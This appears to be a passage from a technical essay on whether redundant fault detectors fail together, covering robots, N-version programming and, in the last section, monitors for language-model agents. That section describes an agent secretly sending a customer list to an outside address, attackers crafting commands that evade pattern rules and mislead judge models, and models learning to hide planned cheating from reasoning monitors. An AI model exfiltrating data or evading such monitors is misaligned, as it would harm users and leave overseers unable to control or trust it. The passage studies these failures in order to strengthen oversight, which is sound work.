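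Biondi and colleagues also suggest using small neural networks as functional monitors, because judging a command may be much easier than producing one. This could reintroduce a dependency that the present design avoids, since a situation missing from the training recordings would be new to both the monitor and the primary controller if they learned from the same ones. Separate recordings would help only if the people who made them did not overlook the same situations.

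### What diversity costs

Every separation in the table adds something that can fail. A second sensor needs a mount, a cable, a driver and a program that compares its readings with those of the other sensors. The comparison can be wrong even when both sensors work. If the delivery robot moves toward a wall at 1 m/s and its lidar data are 100 ms older than its camera data, the two measured distances differ by 10 cm. Setting the allowed difference below 10 cm causes false trips, while setting it well above that misses small errors. On the Lufthansa flight, the program that compared the sensors rejected the only one that was working correctly.

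Adding detectors also adds work to show that the system is safe. Fenn and colleagues explain that aviation practice assigns the strictest development requirements to the monitor and the back-up, so that the complex function can meet less strict ones. This saves money only if the monitor is much simpler than the function it checks. They doubt that this holds for learned functions, since the monitor's developers may have to find where the network performs badly and test for those conditions. Adding a second monitor that uses a different technique repeats much of that effort, and the monitors need consistent timing.

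If the monitor uses images that the network's software has cleaned and rescaled, an error in that software would affect both the monitor and the network. Designers may want to share the software to save effort, but Fenn and colleagues point out that they would also have to develop it to the monitor's standard, so sharing it might not save the effort they hoped.

Fenn and colleagues also discuss an objection to separate sensors. The designers of an architecture called model-centred assurance argue that the monitor should use the same inputs as the primary controller, because the controller will always have better sensors and more computing power. The premise is plausible, since few companies will buy a second set of expensive cameras just for checking, but the conclusion doesn't follow for every fault. By the joint miss rate formula, a detector that misses ten times as many faults can still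 be the better second detector if its misses are independent of the first detector's. A cheap distance sensor can't recognise a pedestrian, but it can detect something solid half a metre away when the camera image has frozen. The objection is strongest where safety depends on fine distinctions that a cheap sensor can't make.

Diverse equipment is also harder to maintain. Two kinds of sensor need two cleaning procedures, two sets of spare parts and technicians who know both. A procedure that is right for one could damage the other. And if a fleet divides its operating hours between two designs, each design accumulates experience at half the rate, so its rare defects take longer to appear. The Ariane programme kept the old alignment function for a similar reason. The Inquiry Board presumes that the engineers thought it unwise to change, without a clear need, software that had worked well on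 Ariane 4. The advantages of proven software last only while the conditions stay the same.

The fault tree can help designers decide where diversity is worth adding. In the example of the frozen camera image, the delivery robot had 0.25 undetected faults per 10,000 hours. Its designers could give the general detector its own distance sensor, which would still leave it missing half of the dangerous situations, or they could add a simple check that each image is new, which would miss 1% of frozen images.

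| Remedy | Undetected, frozen images only | Undetected, with 0.1 unlisted camera faults added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Separate distance sensor | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Check for new images | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Both | 0.051 | 0.101 |

A check of a few lines of code protects against frozen images better than a new sensor does, and adding the sensor as well brings almost no further benefit. The last column assumes that the camera also has unlisted faults, which would mislead every detector that uses it 0.1 times per 10,000 hours. The sensor halves this rate, but the check does not change it. Designers who trust their list of causes should add the check first. The reason to add the sensor is to guard against causes they have not thought of, and the tree contains no figure for those.

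## Testing whether detectors fail together

A fault tree contains only the shared causes that analysts thought of. A test can also reveal joint misses from other causes, because it shows when two detectors miss the same fault, even if no one knows why.

### Injecting faults and recording every verdict

In fault injection, engineers cause faults on purpose and observe how a system responds. For the delivery robot, they could delay commands so that outputs arrive late, repeat an old position reading while the wheels turn, show the cameras unfamiliar scenes, and run a harmless program that makes forbidden jumps. They label each fault with its class, start time and conditions, such as daylight or rain.

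A team has to test every detector on the same faults. If it tests one detector on Monday's faults and another on Tuesday's, it gets two miss rates but can't tell which faults both would miss. The switch to the safe controller also has to be off during the test. Otherwise the first trigger stops the robot, and the team can't tell whether a slower detector would have reported the fault too. Because the safe controller can't take over, the team should run the test in a simulator or on a closed track. A trigger should count as a detection only if it comes early enough that the safe controller could have prevented harm. The team also needs runs without faults to measure false trips.

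Suppose the designers inject 2,000 unfamiliar scenes that the robot's neural network misreads, and compare a camera detector with a lidar detector.

| | Lidar detector reports | Lidar detector misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector reports | 1,776 | 184 | 1,960 |
| Camera detector misses | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |

The camera detector misses 2% of the scenes, the lidar detector misses 10%, and both miss the same 0.8%. Independence predicts 2% × 10% = 0.2%, or four scenes instead of 16. Phi is

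φ = (0.008 − 0.02 × 0.1) / √(0.02 × 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.14

With these miss rates φ can't exceed 0.43, so the correlation is a third of the way to its maximum.

With only 16 joint misses, chance could noticeably affect the estimated joint miss rate. An exact binomial calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46% to 1.3% for that rate. If the two separate miss rates were exactly right, the corresponding interval for φ would be about 0.06 to 0.26. The team can also account for uncertainty in the separate rates by drawing 2,000 faults at random from the log, allowing repeats, recalculating φ, and doing this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate 95% confidence interval for φ.

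The same log shows what each detector adds. Without the camera detector, the number of missed scenes rises from 16 to 200, and without the lidar detector it rises to 40, so the lidar detector catches 24 scenes that nothing else catches. With more detectors, the team can remove each one from the log in turn without injecting new faults. A detector that catches nothing the others miss may still be worth keeping as a backup, so the team should also check what happens when two detectors are removed.

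### How many faults a test needs

If the true joint miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no joint miss in n separate faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most p, the designers need this chance to be no more than 5%, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If two detectors each miss 1% of faults and fail independently, both will miss the same fault 0.01% of the time. Showing that the actual joint miss rate is no higher than this takes about 30,000 faults with no joint misses. With one joint miss, it takes about 47,000 faults, and with two, about 63,000.

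Even detectors with independent misses would probably fail this test. At a true joint-miss rate of 0.01%, 30,000 faults produce three joint misses on average, and the chance of none is only 5%. A limit of 0.03% is more realistic because it allows up to three joint misses in 30,000 faults, and an independent pair has about a 65% chance of meeting it.

The designers need 30,000 faults for each class in which they want to claim such a rate. At one fault a minute, that takes three weeks of continuous testing. If one detector needs a lot of computing time, the designers can run it only on the roughly 300 faults that the other detector misses, but they still have to inject all 30,000 faults and run the other detector on each.

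Those faults also have to be separate events. Suppose the 30,000 faults are images from 300 streets, and a detector that misses one image of a street usually misses the rest. The test then provides little more evidence than 300 separate faults would. With no joint misses among 300 faults, the designers can claim only that the joint miss rate is at most 1%, which is no better than either detector's own miss rate.

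Failing to find a correlation does not establish independence. Suppose two detectors each miss ten of 1,000 faults and never miss the same one. The true rate of shared misses could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 30 times the rate expected if the detectors were independent and corresponds to a correlation (φ) of 0.29.

Some assessors multiply pessimistic miss rates, hoping the added margin covers any dependence between detectors. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) aimed to give this practice a formal basis. The margin may have to be large. If two detectors each miss 1% of faults and the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.3, doubling both rates before multiplying gives 0.04%, while the true joint rate is 0.307%. To match the true rate, the assessor would have to use about 5.5% for each detector.

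Testing is impractical for the strictest targets. Showing a joint failure rate of one in a billion would take three billion tests, or about 95 years at one test a second. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at such low rates. They also consider the subjective arguments for independence too weak to treat it as an axiom.

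### Testing detectors in service

A detector can fail unnoticed, because a working detector is also silent when there is no fault. In a periodic test, operators feed it a known fault and check that its trigger reaches the switching logic. A heartbeat signal is weaker evidence that a detector works, because a program may keep sending it after its fault check has stopped working. Before the day's work, the delivery robot could delay one command and send a stored unfamiliar image to the scene detector. The stored image doesn't test the camera lens, so an operator would also have to hold a test picture in front of it.

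The calculation for a dead switch also applies to a dead detector. If the timing detector fails silently once per 10,000 hours and the operators test it every 200 hours, it is dead about 1% of the time, which roughly doubles its 1% miss rate.

The test schedule can also create a correlation. Suppose two detectors fail silently and independently at a low rate of λ per hour, and the operators test both together every T hours. On average, each detector is dead for a fraction λT/2 of the time. Both are dead for λ²T²/3 of the time, which is more than the product of their individual fractions, λ²T²/4, because both are most likely to be dead just before a test and least likely just after one. If the operators test one detector halfway between tests of the other, the average falls to 5λ²T²/24, which is below that product. For the figures above, both detectors are dead 0.013% of the time with simultaneous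 tests and 0.008% with alternating ones.

Built-in tests make a system more complex. The software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain tests its own hardware extensively. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that features like this led to a program of about 100,000 lines, and that nobody thought it plausible to claim the program was completely correct.

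### Injected faults and unforeseen faults

Fault-injection tests can include only faults that somebody has thought of, so designers who overlook drift in a position sensor when they build a detector will probably leave it out of the test too.

In the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the organisers planted 63 flaws in software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that the finalists' systems found 54 of them, along with 18 real flaws that had been unknown. The systems therefore missed 14% of the planted flaws, but nobody can calculate their miss rate for real flaws without knowing how many of those they missed.

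To check whether a tester shares the weaknesses of the system it tests, Ghanem proposes dividing the tester's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates correlated failure. Suppose the delivery robot's camera detector misses 2% of injected scenes but 10% of the real street scenes that the network misread. The ratio is 5, so either the detector shares some of the network's weaknesses or the injected scenes were too easy. Ghanem also hypothesizes more broadly that AI models fail together when they build, defend and test software, but says nobody has yet measured this across all three roles.

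Operating records alone can't show how often detectors fail together, because they leave out the faults that every detector missed. Suppose one detector reports 90 real faults, another reports 80, and 72 appear in both lists. A standard method for estimating populations gives a total of 90 × 80/72 = 100 faults, of which both detectors missed two. But this method assumes that the detectors miss faults independently. If both had missed 20 faults, the records would look the same. The designers need another source, such as accident reports, complaints from pedestrians or a manual review of randomly chosen recordings. They can also ask a separate team to choose some of the injected faults and keep them secret until the detectors are finished.

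### The Knight-Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence was done in 1986 on programs rather than detectors. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. Engineers had calculated the reliability of such systems by assuming that the programs would fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students write 27 programs separately, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The specification came from an aerospace company's problem, and the researchers had already removed ambiguities found in an earlier experiment. The students agreed not to discuss the work with one another and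 received 15 sample inputs with correct outputs. Each finished program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out the same faults from every program.

They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Each input produced 241 yes-or-no or similar values, and a program failed on that input if any value differed from the reference. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656, just under 1%.

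| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |
| Total | 1,255 |

If the programs failed independently, their separate failure rates imply that two or more would fail on about 126 of the same inputs. The observed number was ten times as high, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number.

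Some pairs were much worse than the total suggests. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.3. Phi for this pair is only 0.59, but that is the highest value possible when one program fails 323 times and the other 936 times. Program 20 could not compensate for any of program 8's failures, which a designer would miss by reading 0.59 as a moderate correlation.

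Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. These shared faults caused very different amounts of joint failure. To determine whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student checked for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. This fault caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. This fault caused each of their programs to fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight inputs.

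The experiment rules out independence for these programs. Knight and Leveson made no claim about other applications and did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. The programs contained 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. The results fit the mechanism that Eckhardt and Lee described, in which some inputs are hard for everyone.

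### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen, criticised the experiment, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Much of the criticism was about the development process, which critics called casual. They considered 200 acceptance tests too few and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their programs before the acceptance test and that the average program failed on only 0.07% of inputs. They also cited another study in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused programs to fail together. They explained that people who write tests may make the same mistakes as people who write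 programs. Designers who inject faults to test detectors face the same problem.

The critics also pointed to their own study, in which six programs had 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of faults was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that this study counted identical faults and did not test whether failures were independent. In Knight and Leveson's own data, four programs had the same cosine error but it caused few joint failures, while other programs failed together because of faults that seemed unrelated.

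Critics also objected that the task was too small to allow diversity, since its specification filled six pages and the one for their own task filled 64. Knight and Leveson replied that both tasks were small by industrial standards. The longer specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which gave its programmers less freedom to differ.

Joseph argued that joint failures matter only if the programs produce the same wrong output, because a voter can detect differing outputs. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. Joseph's objection hardly applies to detectors, because two detectors that miss a fault give the same wrong output by both failing to trigger.

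The reply's strongest evidence is a later NASA experiment, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method similar to the critics', and Kelly took part. After running 921,000 test inputs, the researchers again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. A better development process might still reduce joint failures, but at the time of the reply nobody had tested this in a controlled comparison.

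The reply also reports that groups of three programs from the 1986 experiment, using majority voting, failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, compared with 0.07% for single programs. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on only about 0.0001% of inputs, so assuming independence would have underestimated the voting system's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

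### Programs written by language models

Language models make it possible to produce many versions of a program with little effort, so researchers have returned to the question. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which use a language model to write and test code. The study used the original specification with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

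In a million random tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many joint failures came from one geometric mistake. Two conditions required the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages.

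Majority voting reduced average failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. However, one program caused 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173. Much of the benefit therefore came from outvoting that program, and better acceptance tests might have provided the same benefit.

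*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. The researchers asked twelve models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three kinds of prompt. They discarded the roughly 41% of programs that failed a basic check. Another 40% passed every test, and 19% passed the basic check but failed at least one other test.

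If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, the expected number of joint failures is F₁F₂/T. Nogueira and colleagues subtracted this from the observed number and divided by the standard deviation to get a score, Z. On ordinary tests, the average Z was 2.04, and 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average Z was 3.39 and the share was 71.8%.

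These scores may overstate how much worse the edge cases are. Z equals φ√(T − 1), so it rises with the number of tests, T, even if the correlation, φ, stays the same. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases. The average scores therefore correspond to a φ of roughly 0.7 for ordinary tests and 0.8 for edge cases, and most of the increase in Z comes from the larger number of tests. The method also treats all tests of one type as equally hard, so it can't separate shared mistakes from general difficulty, though both matter for predicting joint failures.

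The researchers then measured how much voting improved the chance of solving a problem completely, as a share of the improvement possible if failures were independent.

| How the three programs compare | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Same model | 27% |
| Different models | 44% |
| Same programming language | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% |
| Same type of prompt | 41% |
| Different types of prompt | 44% |

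Using different models helped most, and changing the prompt hardly helped. Overall, the average success rate rose from 88% for one program to 90% for three and 91% for five. The best pair of models reached 97%, but one of them reached 98% alone.

Programs that failed in different patterns sometimes contained the same error. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same error of using a grid's overall size and ignoring its layout. A designer who compares only a few test results could mistake such programs for diverse ones.

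These results come from short contest problems, and Nogueira and colleagues didn't test the largest models. Detectors that measure different physical quantities may also differ more than programs that all calculate the same answer. The results are most relevant to two detectors that process the same sensor data. For those, the study suggests that having the same model write a second version, even in another language, adds much less protection than it would if the versions failed independently.

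### Multiplying by the probability of imperfection

Littlewood and Rushby propose an argument that allows probabilities to be multiplied even when two components may tend to fail on the same cases. It applies to a system with a complex channel A and a very simple channel B, either of which can make the system safe. At Sizewell B, for example, a simple hard-wired system backs up the software-based one.

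Let p_A be the probability that channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, which is an occasion when the system must act. Littlewood and Rushby call channel B perfect if it will never fail, however long it operates. Let p_B be the probability that B is not perfect.

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, which is that an imperfect B fails whenever A fails.
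3. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands, so A's failure on one demand gives no information about which it is. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

Step 4 would not work with two ordinary failure rates, because the demands that tend to make one channel fail may also tend to make the other fail. In this argument, the worst-case assumption in step 2 already covers such demands.

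#### Where the argument can go wrong

Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, so assessors have to estimate them, and one discovery can change both estimates. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood the requirements, the assessors may also doubt that B is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby put such common causes into a separate probability C and assume that the system always fails when one is present:

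P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

Here P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates. With C at 1 in 100,000, P_A at 1 in 1,000 and P_B at 1 in 100, the result is 2 in 100,000, half of which comes from C. If engineers improved both channels to 1 in 10,000, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. The designers therefore still have to look for common causes.

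This solution works only if C covers all the dependence between the estimates. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues state in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that an assessor's beliefs about the two probabilities will not be independent. Littlewood and Rushby describe another rule that doesn't need this independence, which adds the doubts about the two probabilities. If assessors are 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is too, their doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so they can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100 million.

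The value of p_B is the weakest part of the argument. Engineers can estimate p_A down to about 1 in 10,000 with random tests, provided that the tests match the mix of real demands and the engineers can tell correct responses from wrong ones. No such test measures p_B, the probability of imperfection. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a thoroughly analysed channel, but acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing them.

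Even if B is proved to meet its specification, it can still fail if the specification is wrong. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The fuel computer in charge had been unable to send commands to move fuel between tanks. An independent component monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its low-fuel warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. This rule was wrong, so proving that the warning computer followed it would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby therefore recommend that monitors check safety requirements for the whole system instead of the detailed requirements for one component.

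### One verified detector or several diverse ones

Suppose the delivery robot has a detector that misses 1% of the faults in a class. Its designers can add a diverse detector with the same miss rate, or a simple detector that they verify. If φ is 0.1 for the diverse pair, their joint miss rate is 0.109%. If the simple detector has a 1% chance of being imperfect and C is 0.001%, the joint miss rate is at most about 0.011%, roughly a tenth as high.

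The two pairs carry different risks. The diverse pair will miss about one fault in 900 on average. The verified pair has a 99% chance of missing no faults, except through common causes, and a 1% chance of missing up to one fault in 100. Every robot in the fleet runs the same detector, so an error in the verification would affect all of them at once.

The two options also need different evidence. The designers have to inject tens of thousands of faults to support a low joint miss rate for the diverse pair. For the verified pair, they need far fewer faults, because they only have to estimate the first detector's 1% miss rate, but they must also analyse the second detector thoroughly. If the second detector fails even one test during this assessment, they can no longer claim that it is perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby would have the engineers replace the whole channel.

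A detector can be verified only if someone can state exactly what it must report. A timing detector has such a requirement, since it must report whether an output arrived by its deadline. A stopping-distance detector has one too, although a correct program can still fail to stop the robot if the lidar doesn't register a glass door. There is no exact requirement for recognising every scene that a neural network will misread. The delivery robot's designers could therefore verify the timing and stopping-distance detectors and use most of their fault injection budget on diverse detectors for misread scenes.

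## Checking the actions of language-model agents with several monitors

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database, to work on a task. The model writes an action as text, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result before writing the next action. A single action can delete a company's production database or publish a password. Developers therefore put detectors around the agent, much as engineers do around the neural network in a robot. The agent is the primary controller, and the safe response is usually to refuse the action or pause the agent until a person has reviewed the action.

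Several techniques for physical machines don't carry over to language-model agents. A rover's detector can calculate a braking distance, but no formula shows how close a command is to causing a disaster. Whether an action is a fault depends on its context. Deleting a folder is routine if it holds temporary files and disastrous if it holds the only copy of the customer records. There may also be no time to recover, as when an agent makes a password public. A detector has to judge such an action before the agent carries it out, because one that reads the records afterwards can only limit the damage.

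Meaning is hard to capture in fixed rules, so developers often have a second language model judge the agent's actions. This adds a possible common cause of failure. If both models learned from similar text, the judge may misclassify a dangerous action as harmless for the same reason the agent did.

### What each kind of detector reads

| Detector | Evidence | What it can report | What it tends to miss |
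|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Text of the proposed action | Commands that match a listed pattern | The same effect in other words, and actions that are dangerous only in context |
| Language-model judge | The action, and often the conversation and the agent's written reasoning | Harmful actions in wording that nobody listed | Harm that the text doesn't reveal, and mistakes the judge would make too |
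| Activation probe | Numbers inside the agent's model as it writes | Internal patterns that resemble known bad behaviour | Faults without a familiar pattern, including honest mistakes |
| Network log | Connections between computers | Contact with a forbidden address | Damage on one machine, and data that leaves through a permitted service |

An activation probe is a small classifier that developers train on a language model's internal activity. It resembles the novelty detectors for image networks, but it is usually designed to detect particular kinds of behaviour.

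Monitors that use different evidence may catch different failures. Suppose an agent that maintains a company's servers deletes the backups because it mistakes them for old log files. A rule can block deletions in the backup folder, and a judge may recognise the danger from the folder's name. A probe for deception is unlikely to detect anything, because the agent isn't deceiving anyone, and the network log has no record of the deletion because it happened on one machine.

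In the second case, the agent writes a harmless-looking program and runs it an hour later to send the customer list to an outside address. A rule or judge that reads one action at a time gets only the program's name during the transfer. A judge with the whole session can link the two steps, and the network log records the connection whatever the agent wrote. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of the whole sequence of actions.

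The agent also controls some of the evidence more than the rest. It writes the text that rules and judges read, but it can't alter a network log on a machine it has no access to. Written reasoning is useful only while the agent writes down what it intends. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that mentions its plan to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves the plan out. Training can remove this evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI advises developers to hide the reasoning from the automated graders that reward a model in training, so that the model does not learn to evade monitoring of its reasoning.

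### One rule layer and four judges

Developers often justify a stack of such detectors with the multiplication argument. Yang tested this argument in a single-author preprint in October 2026, using 1,119 written actions labeled "allow", "warn" or "block". The detectors were supposed to stop the 560 "block" actions and let the 379 "allow" actions through. Yang left the 180 "warn" actions out of both counts.

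The rule layer consisted of 174 text patterns from AgentTrust, a program Yang developed to intercept agents' actions. The four judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three sizes of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). They received each action and its parameters without the human-written description, because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the answer.

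| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Opus missed 59 dangerous actions. Haiku missed 29 of these, or almost half, although it missed only about a tenth of dangerous actions overall. The rules missed seven of the 59, or 12%, which is close to their overall miss rate.

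#### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent detectors, all with the same typical miss rate, that would together miss as much as the real set does:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For Haiku and Opus, g is 10.5%, so n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 = 1.3, which means the two judges together were equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 11.9%, and n is 2.06. This is slightly above 2 because both missed the same action slightly less often than they would have if their misses were independent.

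n can be above 1 even when the second detector adds nothing. Suppose a judge misses 10% of dangerous actions, and a rule layer misses 50%, including all those that the judge misses. The rules then add nothing, but g is 22% and n is 1.54. Yang therefore reports a floor beside each value, which is what n would be if the weaker detector missed everything the better one missed.

The miss rate also depends on how "review" answers, which pass the action to a person, are scored. GPT-5.5 gave this answer for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Yang measured its miss rate as 1.4% counting those actions as caught and 9.8% counting them as missed. The table above counts them as caught. The results below use strict scoring, which counts only blocked actions as caught.

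| Set of detectors | Multiplication-equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |

All four judges together missed 19 dangerous actions, or 3.4%, while the rules combined with a single judge missed between 7 and 14. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on the scoring, and in each case GPT-5.5 looked better when "review" counted as a catch. The strict scoring, which doesn't count "review" as a catch, suits a system in which nobody is available to review the actions. The lenient scoring is fairer if people review them promptly and well.

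Adding a judge from another company did not help much. Yang ran a DeepSeek model on two of the study's three sets of actions, which together contained 431 dangerous actions. Pairing it with each of the other judges gave 1.26 to 1.34 layers under the strict scoring, and pairing it with the rules gave 1.83.

#### What an extra detector adds

A detector's own miss rate was a poor predictor of how many more dangerous actions it stopped when added to other detectors. Under the strict scoring, GPT-5.5 and any two of the Claude judges together let through 19 to 25 dangerous actions. Adding the remaining Claude judge stopped at most six of these, while adding the rules stopped 17 to 22.

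Yang then added a package of rules for cloud services, which cut the miss rate of the rule layer alone from 13.9% to 11.1%. The package stopped none of the actions that any set of three judges had missed, because nearly all its new catches were actions that every judge already caught. A much cruder list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions but stopped a few that some sets of three judges had missed. A team that compared only the separate miss rates would therefore have chosen the cloud package over the list.

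#### How far the result goes

The rules had an advantage on most of the data because Yang's project had tuned them on one set of 300 actions and added more rules when a second set of 630 exposed gaps. They missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of these sets. On the external set, which covered cloud services and other areas that the rules were not written for, they missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%. When the rules miss half of the dangerous actions, only the other monitor in the pair can catch them, however independent the two may be. The external set is also too small to distinguish the two kinds of pair. Within each set, most of the confidence intervals overlap, and the two kinds separate clearly only when Yang pools all three sets.

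Yang did not establish that the rules and judges are independent. One planned test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that the rules miss an action the judge also misses, divided by the odds that they miss one the judge catches. Independence gives a ratio of 1. To pass, a pair's ratio had to lie between 0.5 and 2 with reasonable confidence, and none of the four pairs passed. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02, which is compatible with strongly correlated misses. The data contain too few joint misses to narrow the interval.

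Yang also tested the detectors on another team's collection of risky command-line programs. Of the 558 programs that Yang could compare, the rules missed 77% and the judges missed 60% to 73%. The rule-and-judge pairs were now only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, although the pairs of judges still overlapped more. Yang could not determine how much of the judges' overlap comes from shared difficulty, with estimates ranging from 32% to 62% depending on the method.

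None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the detectors. Someone who knows the 174 patterns can write a command that matches none of them and add text to it to mislead the judge. The two misses would then have a common cause, the attacker, so a value near 2 offers no assurance against such an attack.

The judges can change without notice. Yang requested one version of Opus, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had replied. Versions can differ greatly. In one collection, a newer Sonnet missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and falsely flagged 4 of the 379 harmless ones. In another, an older Sonnet missed 21 and falsely flagged 76. Some of this difference may come from the way Yang collected the answers. The contrast between the two kinds of pair remained despite these changes, but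 it is clearly unsafe to reuse one version's miss rate for the next.

Yang's study includes no probes, but it summarises an earlier experiment by Alotaibi and colleagues with seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Two of the defences were probes of the model's internal activations. Misses were positively correlated in all fifteen measurable pairs, with phi between 0.30 and 0.75. The attacker in that experiment did adapt, and every measured defence depended on the same model. Reading activations instead of text therefore does not guarantee independent misses.

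### Why language models make the same mistakes

Two larger studies compared language models with one another on ordinary questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
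|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The random figure is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions had ten possible answers instead of four. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no published connection between them, so buying models from two suppliers may not add any diversity.

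When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from one company, shared an underlying architecture or were more accurate. A regression on the Helm data implies that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy would give the same answer in about 13 percentage points more of these cases than two models of average accuracy, while coming from the same company would add only about two points.

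These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err. They are not joint miss rates, since two models could score 100% and still almost never err together. The measure also has little meaning for judges that only allow or block, because two such judges that are both wrong about an action must have given the same answer.

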